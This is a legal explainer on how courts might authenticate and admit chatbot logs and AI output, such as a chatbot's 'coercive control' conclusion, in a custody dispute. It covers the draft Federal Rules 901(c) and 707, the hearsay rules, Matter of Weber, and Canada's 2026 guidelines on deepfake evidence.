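A consortium of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute has published a short guide for judges on suspected fakes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, described the guide in the papers for its May meeting. The guide advises judges to ask where the item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone has altered it and what else supports it. These questions suit chat logs well, particularly the one about access, since several people may have used a family tablet.

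### When one side says the log is fake

Ben's easiest response to Line A is to say that Ana made it up with AI. Judges can already reject that claim if he has no evidence for it. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show the jury how easily someone can fake a text message. The trial judge refused, and a federal appeals court agreed because the defence hadn't tried to connect the demonstration to the messages in that case.

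Furman, the judge who chairs the federal committee, cites *Peterson* in a May 2026 report that also contains the working draft of a new Rule 901(c). The draft would apply when a party claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item of evidence. The opponent must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", so calling the log a fake would not be enough. If the opponent does so, the proponent must then convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft's text and explanatory note both put this second burden on the proponent, so a summary earlier in the report that puts it on the opponent is plainly a slip.

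Under the ordinary standard, a judge who doubted Ana's log could still admit it if a reasonable person might believe it was genuine, but the second step in the draft would require the judge to exclude it. The note adds that testimony from a witness with knowledge, normally enough to authenticate an item, usually won't be enough at this stage, because the witness may sincerely believe that a fake is real.

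That reasoning works for a voice recording that somebody sent to Ana, but it works badly for her own log, because she knows whether she had the conversation. If she swears that she did and Ben has evidence that she didn't, one of them is probably lying. The judge would have to decide whom to believe, preferably after checking the account records.

The draft expressly defines generative AI to include systems that create text, so the rule would cover chat logs. But the rule is about fabricated evidence, and text written by AI isn't necessarily fabricated. Ana offers Line C as something a chatbot wrote. If a chatbot did write it to her on the date shown, it is authentic, even if it is wrong about Ben. To challenge it under the draft, Ben would need something like evidence that Ana had asked another chatbot, the week before the hearing, to compose four months of plausible conversation.

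If Ana had instead typed the false messages herself, or edited the page in her browser, the draft wouldn't apply, because no generative AI fabricated anything. Ben could rely only on the ordinary, low standard. The committee limited the draft to generative AI after reading a report by Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, who argued that a broader term would invite pointless challenges to automatic transcripts and to video that someone had merely sharpened. Her argument is a good one for video, since convincing fake video is hard to make without generative AI. But anyone can forge text by hand, and under the draft those cruder forgeries would face an easier test than logs faked with AI.

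The draft would also require anyone who plans to argue that an item is fake to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge orders otherwise. In a custody case, the notice would be as useful as the two steps, because a parent without a lawyer can't find a forensic examiner during a hearing.

Without a rule, courts may handle deepfake claims differently. Daniel Capra, the professor who prepares the committee's drafts, wrote that New York's highest court appeared to have put the burden on the proponent of a video to show that it wasn't a deepfake, even though the opponent had given no reason to suspect one. A dissenting judge in that case invoked the committee's draft. If family judges took the majority's approach to chat logs, Ben could put Ana to considerable expense just by claiming that a log was a deepfake. The draft's first step would prevent that, probably without harming honest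 opponents. For now the draft isn't law, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI evidence project.

### How often judges meet fakes

The committee held back partly because so few judges have faced the problem. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges. Of the 931 who replied (a 45% response rate), 15 said that a party had challenged a video, photograph or audio item as a deepfake, and 10 of those had seen it happen once.

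These fifteen judges had seen evidence challenged, which doesn't mean the evidence was fake. The researchers could trace only four of the cases. One was an argument over a zoomed-in clip. In another, an expert's report on a disputed video arrived too late, so the court's order gives little guidance on how to decide such a challenge. In the third, an informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence, and prosecutors had indicted an innocent person because of it. The court file for that person's case records no dispute about the evidence, and the truth came out only when a judge sentenced the informant. In the fourth, the researchers found no dispute on the docket. So a search of court records for rulings on deepfakes would miss even a case like the third, in which a fake did serious harm.

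Judges who had never faced a challenge favoured a new rule by 55% to 45%, but only five of the fifteen who had faced one favoured it. Fifteen is too few to support much of a conclusion, but judges who have had to use the existing rules may find them more adequate.

The survey is weak evidence about chat logs. The researchers defined a deepfake as an image, video or audio, so a judge who had seen a forged text conversation would have been correct to answer no. They also asked only federal judges, who don't handle divorces. Erica Yew, a California state judge, told NBC News that forged audio could easily lead to a protective order. She thinks fake or altered evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, and she knows of no central place where courts can record it. Forged logs also seem likely to do the most damage in protective order cases, because the first hearing often takes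 place without the accused person.

The leading American example of a court catching a fake is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in a California court. The plaintiffs asked the court to rule for them without a trial and attached a video of a supposed witness. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes a fuzzy face on which little moved except the lips, and a jarring cut after which the same movements repeated. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected nine of the exhibits and, in September 2025, imposed a terminating sanction, which ended the plaintiffs' case.

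The plaintiffs' explanation made matters worse. They said that an iPhone 6 Plus running a 2010s-era operating system had captured the video, but their account also depended on Apple's AI features. The court pointed out, in a passage EDRM quotes, that those features need an iPhone 15 Pro or later. A person forging a chat log could make a similar mistake, for instance by dating a conversation before the company released the model that supposedly wrote the replies.

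But nobody can spot a fake log the way they might spot that video, because typed text has no lip movements or blinking to check. People may not be able to spot fake video reliably either. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), point out that the federal rules rest on an unstated assumption that judges and juries can tell real media from synthetic media well enough for the system to work. OpenAI has warned that courts may have no reliable way to identify deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026). One advantage of chat logs over a stray video is that the company that ran the conversation may still hold its own copy. A court could compare the printout with that copy, provided that Ana hasn't deleted it and agrees to an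 export.

### Canada's guidance

Canadian judges have had written guidance on this since October 2026, when the Canadian Judicial Council released new guidelines (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The Council's members are the country's chief justices and other senior judges. Its guidelines are not binding, but they explain how to apply existing law to digital evidence that AI may have affected.

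The defence lawyer Lee (2026) writes in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the guidelines tell judges to consider authentication, reliability and weight separately. Judges should also distinguish a challenge to a file from a challenge to what the file shows. Storage records can help prove that nobody changed a recording after it was saved, but not that the recording was true to begin with. This distinction is also useful for Line A. A perfect export might prove that Ana typed it at 9:14 p.m. on 3 March, but Ben could accept that and still insist that he arrived on time and sober.

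The Council takes much the same view of bare accusations as the American draft. It warns judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, and not to dismiss one without considering it. Evidence that could support such a claim includes unexplained edits, missing originals, gaps in a file's history, and a motive to fabricate the file. In a custody fight both parents have a motive, so motive alone can't count for much.

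The Council cites *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario trial of a man accused of assaulting and impersonating a police officer. CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026) explains that the officer's body camera and the camera in his car both recorded the encounter, and that the accused questioned whether the evidence was authentic. The judge accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected the claim because nothing supported it. Ana's log has no second recording to corroborate it, but a text to her sister that evening saying "he's late again" would help in a similar way.

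The guidelines also warn that commercial deepfake detectors are good enough for screening but not for deciding whether an item is real. Judges should treat a detector's result as an aid, and a party who relies on one should call an expert to explain its method and error rates. For a chat log, even a perfect detector would be close to useless, because half the text in a genuine log came from AI. If it flagged Ana's own messages, the reason might only be that she used a chatbot to tidy her spelling.

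Ontario may turn some of this into binding rules. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a committee there has draft civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. The rules wouldn't automatically apply to a custody case, because Ontario has separate rules for family proceedings.

### Making the other side read the rest

A genuine log can still mislead. Ana could tell a chatbot to describe Ben as controlling and then print only its reply. No authentication rule would exclude the printout, since it is exactly what she says it is. Ben's remedy is to get the rest of the conversation before the judge.

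Under Rule 106, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other can immediately require the judge to hear any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness belongs with it. Since an amendment in December 2023, this applies even if the added material would otherwise be hearsay.

Suppose Ben offers Line B, "I lost my temper and threw a plate," and Ana's next message reads, "He was blocking the kitchen door and wouldn't let me out." Ana can insist that the judge read that message immediately, because Line B alone gives a false picture of the evening. But she can't use the rule to bring in four months of complaints, since most of them have nothing to do with the plate.

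If Ana offers Line A, Ben will want the judge to see Line B. He can offer it himself when his turn comes, without relying on Rule 106. The rule would only get Line B in sooner, and only if fairness required the judge to consider the two lines together. It probably does if both lines describe 3 March, but probably not if the plate flew in January.

Rule 106 covers "statements", and chatbot replies may not count because the hearsay rules define a statement as something a person asserts. But that definition applies only to the hearsay rules, and judges have general authority over how the parties present evidence. A judge is very unlikely to agree to read Line C but refuse to look at the message that produced it.

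### Line B in Ben's hands

Once the log is genuine and reasonably complete, the hearsay rule applies very differently to its three lines. Line B is the easiest to admit, because a party's own words aren't hearsay when her opponent offers them. Ben can offer "I lost my temper and threw a plate" to prove that Ana threw one, without showing that she knew the message was damaging when she wrote it or that she can't testify.

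Ana can object that she was venting, or that she thought nobody would read the conversation. Neither objection makes the line inadmissible, but she can make both points in her testimony. A sensible judge will give them some weight, because people exaggerate their own faults to a sympathetic listener, just as they exaggerate other people's.

Ana's side of the log may also contain other people's words. If she pasted in an email from her sister and asked what to make of it, Ben would need some sign beyond the pasting that she agreed with the email before he could treat it as her own statement.

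### Line A in Ana's hands

Ana can't use the same route for Line A, "Ben was forty minutes late on 3 March and smelled of drink," because the exemption covers a party's words only when the other side offers them. She can simply testify about that evening herself, but she might still want the log, because a message from the time is more persuasive than a memory and Ben will probably say she invented the story for the case. To offer Line A as proof that he was late and smelled of drink, she needs an exemption or an exception, and several look promising at first.

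One exception covers present sense impressions, which are statements describing an event, made while the speaker is perceiving it or immediately afterwards. They are allowed because the speaker has had no time to forget or make something up. Courts usually measure the gap in minutes. In *United States v. Blakey* (1979), a federal appeals court accepted a gap of up to 23 minutes, which is among the longer ones courts have allowed. If Ben left at 7 p.m., Ana has a good argument that the exception covers Line A if she typed it at 7:05, but almost certainly not if she typed it at midnight.

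The wording of the line counts against her. Someone writing at the door would more naturally type "Ben's just turned up forty minutes late." Ana wrote "was" and gave the date, which suggests she was looking back. The time in the log would settle the question, so she could lose this exception if her screenshot doesn't show times. A separate exception for excited utterances allows a longer gap, but it requires a startling event, which a late handover hardly is, and a speaker who is still under its stress.

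The exception for recorded recollection allows a longer delay between the event and the writing. Ana would have to testify that she once knew what happened but can't now remember it well enough to testify fully and accurately, that she wrote the message while the event was fresh in her mind, and that the message was accurate. A message typed at midnight could easily qualify. She could then read Line A aloud, although only Ben could put the page itself into evidence.

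The difficulty is that Ana probably does remember Ben arriving at the door smelling of drink, as most parents would. She might well have forgotten whether he was thirty minutes late or forty, and the exception could cover that detail. But to use it for the drink, she would have to tell the judge that she can't properly remember the most important fact of the evening, which would look very bad in a custody case. It would be simpler for her to look at the log to jog her memory and then testify from memory. Ben's lawyer can ask to see whatever she looked at and question her about it.

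Ana's most useful route is the rule for prior consistent statements, which applies only if she testifies, faces cross-examination about the message, and her credibility is attacked. If Ben's lawyer suggests that she invented the drinking to win custody, she can answer with Line A, provided she wrote it before she had that motive. This condition comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Tome v. United States* (1995). Prosecutors accused a father of abusing his young daughter, and the defence argued that the girl had made up the story so that she could live with her mother. The Court held that her earlier statements could rebut that claim only if she made them before the alleged motive arose.

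So the judge would have to decide when Ana's motive began. If she and Ben were getting along in March and the custody dispute started in June, Line A is admissible once Ben's lawyer accuses her of inventing the story. If they were already fighting over the children in March, it isn't. Ben might use the rest of the log to prove the earlier date. For example, if Ana had asked the chatbot in February "how do I get full custody?", that would show she already had the motive.

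Under a 2014 amendment, Ana can also use a prior consistent statement to answer an attack on her credibility on some other ground, such as a poor memory. If Ben's lawyer argues that she has confused 3 March with another evening, Line A answers that directly because it names the date, even if she already wanted custody when she wrote it. A careful lawyer might therefore choose not to attack her memory.

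Two other options, both hearsay exceptions, are weaker. The exception for a person's present state of mind would admit "I'm frightened of Ben tonight" as proof that she was frightened, but not as proof of the remembered events that frightened her. The exception for business records won't make Line A admissible either, even with a certificate from OpenAI. It depends on people recording facts as part of their job, and Ana wasn't working when she wrote about her former husband.

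Some messages contain two statements. If Ana had typed "Ben told me he'd had three beers," Ben's remark wouldn't be hearsay when she offers it against him. But her typed report of it would be hearsay, and she would need one of the routes above to get it admitted. She would do better to testify to what Ben told her, which the hearsay rule wouldn't bar.

Custody cases rarely have a jury, so a judge who excludes Line A has usually already read it. Judges are supposed to disregard excluded evidence, and most presumably try to. Ben's objection is still worth making, because without Line A, Ana's case has to rest on evidence he can test.

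### Line C and the problem of agreement

The hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to a chatbot's statement such as "This is a pattern of coercive control," even if it reads like a witness's accusation, because no person made it. Furman's report gives a practical reason for this view, since the cure for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Older cases about simpler machines also support it. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker on a Google Earth satellite image wasn't hearsay, because the program had placed it automatically.

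Oddly, the hearsay rule may exclude Ana's own account of what she saw, but it doesn't exclude the opinion of a chatbot that saw nothing. Ben has to rely on other objections to Line C, chiefly that nobody has shown the chatbot's conclusion to be reliable.

Ana can take only limited advantage of this. Suppose the chatbot had replied, "So Ben was forty minutes late and smelled of drink." It would only have been repeating what Ana told it, so a court should treat the reply as Ana's own statement and apply the hearsay rule to it. Otherwise anyone could get round the rule by typing an accusation into a chatbot and printing the answer.

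Ana might also offer Line C for a purpose that doesn't depend on whether it is true. If Ben claims that she left without reason, Line C helps explain why she packed a bag that night. The judge can consider it only as something she had read, without drawing any conclusion from it about Ben, though this is difficult in practice.

Agreeing with something the chatbot wrote would mostly hurt Ana's case. If a party shows that she accepts someone else's statement as true, her opponent can use it against her as though it were her own. Suppose the chatbot had written, "It sounds as if you threw the plate to frighten him," and Ana had replied, "Yes, I suppose I did." Ben could offer the whole exchange as Ana's admission of an intention she never put into words herself. Her lawyer could argue that the hearsay rules refer to adopting a "statement" and that a chatbot's sentence isn't one. That argument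 would probably fail, because the "yes" is plainly hers and means nothing without the sentence it answers.

Agreeing with Line C wouldn't help Ana use it as evidence. If she had replied "That's exactly what it is," she would have made the accusation herself, and it would be hearsay when she offered it to prove what Ben did. Courts sometimes treat a person's silence as agreement, but only when someone in that position would naturally have objected. People often ignore what a chatbot tells them, so a judge should be very slow to infer anything from Ana's failure to correct one.

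### A witness's own log

Suppose Ana's sister also talked to a chatbot. She testifies that Ana has never thrown anything, but Ben has a message in which she told the chatbot, "Ana threw another plate on Sunday." The sister isn't a party, so her message is hearsay if Ben offers it to prove that Ana threw the plate. Under the older federal rule, he could use it only to attack the sister's credibility. The judge might then disbelieve her testimony, but couldn't treat the message as evidence that Ana threw the plate.

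The amendment that Chief Justice Roberts sent to Congress removes this restriction. It takes effect on 1 December 2026 unless Congress passes a law to stop it, which Congress very rarely does with such amendments.

Whether this helps Ben in a custody case depends on the state. California has long accepted a witness's inconsistent statements as evidence that those statements are true, while other states keep something like the older federal rule and may or may not follow the change.

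Ben would still have to authenticate the message, and his sister would have to answer questions about it. She might say she was joking, or that she wasn't there on Sunday and was only repeating what Ben had told her. If she was repeating him, Ben would be using his own words to prove his claim about the plate, and the hearsay rule would keep them out.

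## The chatbot's own conclusions as evidence and proposed Rule 707

The hearsay rule may keep out what Ana's sister told a chatbot, but it probably won't keep out Line C, "This is a pattern of coercive control," because no person made that statement. If Ana offers Line C to prove how Ben behaved, his objection would have to be that it is unreliable. American law has a demanding reliability test for expert testimony, but it is unclear whether that test covers a chatbot's printout.

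### An opinion without an expert

Suppose Ana hires a psychologist who testifies that Ben's behaviour amounts to coercive control. Ana must persuade the judge that the opinion meets the requirements of Rule 702. If the psychologist used an AI system to form her opinion, the judge examines that use as part of the psychologist's method. Ben's lawyer can ask the psychologist why she never interviewed Ben.

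Suppose Ana doesn't hire the psychologist and just gives the judge the printout. Furman wrote in his May 2026 report for the federal evidence committee that Rule 702 is "not clearly applicable" to AI output offered without an expert. A party might offer the output directly, with a certificate showing that a computer system produced it, or through an ordinary witness who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Ana is that sort of witness, because she can swear that she typed her messages and that the chatbot replied with Line C, but she can't explain why it did.

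The result is perverse, because the psychologist's opinion has to pass a test that the chatbot's opinion might not have to pass. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap.

Ben already has some protection. A judge can exclude Line C as unfairly prejudicial under Rule 403, and a sensible judge probably would. Rule 901(b)(9) offers less protection than it seems to. It lets a party authenticate a computer's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result", but the judge only has to find that a reasonable person could believe it does. A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, discusses the complaint that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. It also reports that a memo to the committee warned against simply abolishing the rule, because parties use it to authenticate much simpler machine output.

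### The expert who asked Copilot

The best-known American ruling on a chatbot's calculations is *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), from a New York court that handles estates. Susan Weber managed a trust for her nephew Owen, and the trust owned a holiday house on Cat Island in the Bahamas. Owen argued that she should have sold the house years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming that $250,000 had gone into a Vanguard index fund at the end of 2004.

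Ranson had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot. At the hearing he couldn't remember what he had typed. He also couldn't say which sources Copilot had relied on or how it arrived at an answer.

The judge then used a court computer to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in that fund on 31 December 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. Copilot returned $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. On two other court computers, the same question produced $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

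The three answers lie within about 0.3% of each other. Schopf conceded that the differences weren't large but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. He was right that something had gone wrong, since a calculation with fixed inputs has one correct answer. But the spread is a poor measure of the size of the error, because three answers that nearly agree could all be 15% too high. A spreadsheet built from the fund's published returns would have been a much better check than asking Copilot twice more.

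He also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. It replied "You bet", but when he asked about using its calculations in court, it recommended that experts verify them first. He inferred that Copilot's developers recognised that a trained person needs to supervise it. This is weak reasoning, because a chatbot's description of its own reliability is more output from the system whose reliability is in doubt. His stronger point was that Ranson had called the use of such tools generally accepted in his field but couldn't name a publication to support that.

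Owen would have lost anyway, because Ranson had started his calculation more than three years too early, cited an outdated version of the governing statute and left out the $485,000 from the trust's eventual sale of the house. The judge still ruled that a lawyer must disclose the use of AI before offering AI-generated evidence, and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. In this hearing, named after a 1923 case, the judge decides whether the method is generally accepted in its field.

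In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court found that AI-assisted software for analysing DNA passed that test. As Schopf noted, experts in that case had explained the software's mathematics and discussed peer-reviewed articles about it at a full hearing. Ranson had offered nothing comparable for Copilot.

*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the ruling for treating AI as special. Experts who use spreadsheets already have to share them so the other side can check the assumptions, and on this view they should have to share their chatbot questions for the same reason. A general reminder to "show their work" would then have been enough. That is probably right for Ranson, who was there to answer questions. Such a reminder would help Ben much less, because if Ana offers Line C on its own, nobody in court can show the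 work behind it.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model scores every candidate based on the whole conversation so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities and then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a lower-scoring candidate. If candidate *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is exp(*z_i*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*/*T*) over all the candidates. Suppose the reply to Line A has begun "This is", and at a temperature of 1 the candidates are "a" at 50%, "worrying" at 30% and "hard" at 20%. Halving the temperature raises "a" to about 66%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software almost always picks "a".

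One randomly drawn token early on can change the whole reply, because the model scores each later token based on the ones already written. If the reply starts with "This is a pattern of", the model more or less has to name a pattern, but if it starts with "This is hard to judge from", the model will probably ask Ana for more information. The same model, given the same message a minute apart, can therefore accuse Ben of abuse in one reply and not in the other.

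A chatbot's answers can vary even when the temperature is zero. Companies process many users' requests together, and small rounding differences that depend on how the work is grouped can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. A chatbot that searches the web may also find different pages each time, and the company may have replaced the model since the last attempt. Nobody testified about which of these happened on the court computers in Saratoga County.

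A 0.3% difference may not matter much in a sum of money, but Line C is a label that a chatbot either applies to Ben or doesn't. Ben's lawyer could hire someone to put Ana's messages to the same model a hundred times. If the accusation appeared in 55 replies, Line C would be little better as evidence than a coin toss. If it appeared in 97, Ana could say the result was stable, but not that it was correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

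### The text published in 2025

Mondaq's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* quotes the committee's first draft of Rule 707, which went out for public comment in August 2025. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would have applied to a person giving the same evidence. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met the requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d). The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, so a thermometer reading would not have had to meet those requirements.

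The draft therefore applied only when a human witness would have needed expertise to make the same statement, and it required the machine's output to be as reliable as an expert's testimony. It wouldn't apply to a phone's record that Ben's call came in at 7:12 p.m., because reporting the time of a call takes no expertise.

### The May 2026 redraft

After the public comments, the committee rewrote the rule almost entirely. The redraft, which Furman reproduces in full, covers evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence" and keeps the comparison with a human expert. It states the requirements of Rule 702 instead of referring to them. The party offering the output must establish that it will help whoever decides the facts, that it is based on sufficient facts or data, that reliable principles and methods produced it, and that it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the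 case.

The main addition is that the party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that found a low rate of error. The committee had considered two stricter versions. One would always have required an expert to establish reliability, and the other would also have required the expert to appear at trial for cross-examination.

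The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice, so that Ben wouldn't see Line C for the first time at the hearing. The redraft replaces the exception for simple instruments with one for facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Capra, the committee's drafter, gave distances from Google Maps as an example. If Ben claimed his drive to the handover was sixty miles, Ana could still use a map to show that it was six.

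A judge would very likely apply the redrafted rule to Line C. The redraft takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute, which covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. Congress wasn't thinking of chatbots that comfort people, and a lawyer could quibble over whether Line C influences an environment. But the committee's explanatory note describes AI more simply, as using a computer to make predictions or draw inferences from existing data, and Line C is an inference from Ana's messages.

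The note also lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough to produce a valid output, including whether the training data represents the kind of people in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- which records the system keeps, which it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it
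- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the system works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose

These factors suit specialised software, such as a DNA program that a laboratory has used for years, but are harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI or Anthropic may publish hundreds of pages of tests on a model without testing whether it can recognise coercive control from one parent's messages. The note warns about this as "function creep", the use of a system for a purpose its makers didn't intend.

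### Line C under the four tests

The tests apply only if Line C is the sort of thing that only an expert could say in court, which it probably is. A friend who had watched Ben take Ana's phone could describe what she saw, and might even call it controlling. The chatbot has no firsthand knowledge of the event, and a witness without firsthand knowledge can generally give an opinion only as an expert.

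Line C is weak on helpfulness. A psychologist might help the judge by explaining why a frightened person stays with a partner, or why she might not call the police. Line C contains only a conclusion, with no explanation of that kind. The judge can read Ana's messages herself, and it is her job to decide what they show.

Line C most clearly fails the requirement of sufficient facts. A pattern takes more than one event, and Line A describes one late, possibly drunken arrival. A longer log describing thirty occasions on which Ben checked Ana's phone or withheld money would help her somewhat, because the chatbot would have had something resembling a pattern to assess. Experts may also assume that a client's account is true, as long as the judge later finds that it is. But custody evaluators usually interview both parents, and the chatbot had only Ana's version. A model that reasoned better would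 still lack Ben's account.

To show that the chatbot used reliable methods, Ana would first have to identify its method, but nobody can fully trace how a large model gets from a message to a particular sentence. The committee's note recommends that judges usually exclude the output of a process that nobody can explain. Under the note, a judge could still admit the output if an expert described how the developer trained the system and presented studies showing that it is seldom wrong.

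Researchers could run such a study by collecting several hundred cases in which trained evaluators had heard from both partners, giving a chatbot only one partner's messages from each, and counting how often its conclusion matched the evaluators'. They would need to report false accusations separately from missed abuse, since a model that called every unhappy relationship coercive would never miss a real case. They would also have to test the version of the model that Ana used. Without a test like this, a model's ability to prove hard theorems is no evidence that it can judge a marriage from one partner's messages.

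The last requirement is that the method be applied reliably to this case. Even a well-tested chatbot might have produced Line C under untested conditions, such as Ana's standing instructions to be supportive. If she kept requesting new replies until one accused Ben, she can hardly present that reply as the result of a reliable process.

Ana would also have to find an expert, and it isn't obvious what kind. A computer scientist could explain how the model works but not what coercive control looks like, and a psychologist the reverse. If Ana can afford a psychologist, she should ask for an assessment of the family and leave Line C out. Furman reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, read the redraft as sometimes allowing an expert to give a written statement instead of testifying. That would reduce the cost, but not enough to make Line C worth including.

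Ben could attack Line C more easily. The note suggests that an opponent might discredit AI output by showing that the system has contradicted itself. Ben could describe the same evening to the same chatbot from his own side. If it called Ana's plate-throwing a pattern of abuse, he could show the judge both replies.

### What the critics and supporters said

The committee had received 59 written comments on the published draft by the February 2026 deadline. Only three supported it without reservation, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The critics raised quite different objections, and the redraft addresses some better than others.

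The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected to the word "machine" because an ordinary computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. Most of the other commenters also found the term too broad, so the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence".

Roth had proposed the term "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording seems better than the committee's because Line C would be just as hard to test if a simple program had produced it from a checklist, and a court that uses her term never has to decide which software counts as AI.

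The foundation also objected that the rule would backfire. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) praises the draft's aims but predicts that its text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Parties could read a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert as encouragement not to call one. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". She is right logically, since the draft only adds requirements. The foundation's worry is more plausible as a prediction about behaviour. A judge who would now reject Line C on instinct might feel obliged to hear arguments about it if a rule described how to get it admitted. The redraft's presumption that a party needs an expert should remove most of that risk.

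The American Bar Association called the proposed rule redundant, arguing that the existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Those rules do handle it when an expert presents the analysis, as Ranson did. The objection is much weaker when no expert presents it, which is the situation Rule 707 is meant to cover.

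The Justice Department told the committee in May that it would prefer no Rule 707. Elizabeth Shapiro, its representative, said the anticipated problem hadn't yet appeared in court. She argued that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She worried that Rule 707 would cover familiar technologies that combine AI with other software, and thought judges would disagree about which facts needed no proof.

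Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the same meeting that the problem already exists. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a company whose tools extract data from phones. She accepted that an exact copy of a phone might not need an expert, but argued that if an AI tool uses the copy to infer who is close to whom, the result is an opinion that someone should have to defend. The American Civil Liberties Union also said that parties are already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

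Both sides have an interest in the rule, since prosecutors offer a great deal of machine output and would bear much of its burden, while defenders would gain a new objection. But the defenders have the better argument. Rule 611 lets a judge ask for an expert but sets no standard for when she should, so a defendant's protection depends on which judge he gets. Owens's distinction also fits Ana's case well. An export of her log is like the copy of the phone, and Line C is like the inference.

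The American College of Trial Lawyers, an invitation-only association of courtroom lawyers, endorsed the rule in February. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the main reason, that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and parties shouldn't be able to use it to avoid the safeguards that apply to experts. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, filed a comment, *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), on the last day of the comment period. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule* (2026) lists Tad Thomas as the association's speaker at the January hearing.

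Some commenters wanted requirements for AI evidence that were separate from Rule 702. The committee refused because that would create two standards for the same output, one when an expert presents it and another when no expert does. The decision was sound because a looser standard for AI evidence would give Ana a reason to drop her psychologist and offer the psychologist's software output alone.

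### From publication to further study

The committee began studying AI in 2023. It approved the first draft of Rule 707 in May 2025, and the Standing Committee, the body above it, agreed in June to publish the draft. Public comment ran from August 2025 to 16 February 2026, with hearings on 15 and 29 January. Furman wrote that the committee sought comment partly to learn whether any rule was necessary.

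On 7 May 2026, the committee considered the redraft. Members preferred the version that ordinarily requires an expert, and agreed that the changes were too large to adopt without publishing the rule again. Instead of publishing it, they decided unanimously to discuss it further in the autumn with lawyers and technical experts, together with the draft rule on fabricated evidence. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, described this as a decision to "dramatically delay action".

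The delay is long because federal rules go through a fixed sequence of steps. If the committee published a new draft in August 2027, comments would close early in 2028. The draft would then need approval from the evidence committee, the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court. The Court must send new rules to Congress by 1 May for them to take effect that December, so Rule 707 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) also put the rule more than three years away, and suggests that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to need one.

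The committee scheduled the discussion for its 15 October meeting, which PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* places in Boston. Before the meeting, the business-backed group Lawyers for Civil Justice submitted *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, which treats the need for either AI rule as an open question. A Law360 headline describes the judiciary as stuck in an "AI Rulemaking Rut" while lawyers and judges protest. The Standing Committee next meets in January 2027.

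Waiting to adopt a rule has an advantage because AI is changing so quickly that a definition written in 2026 could look odd by 2029, and judges will have decided more cases by then. But it leaves people who face AI output in court in the meantime without a specific rule to rely on. A good lawyer can make the same arguments under Rules 403 and 702, while a parent without a lawyer may not know that there is anything to object to.

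### State courts

Rule 707 wouldn't bind the state judge in Ana's custody case even if it took effect. But the judge can adopt the committee's reasoning now and hold that a party can't avoid the state's expert rule by offering a chatbot's conclusions without an expert.

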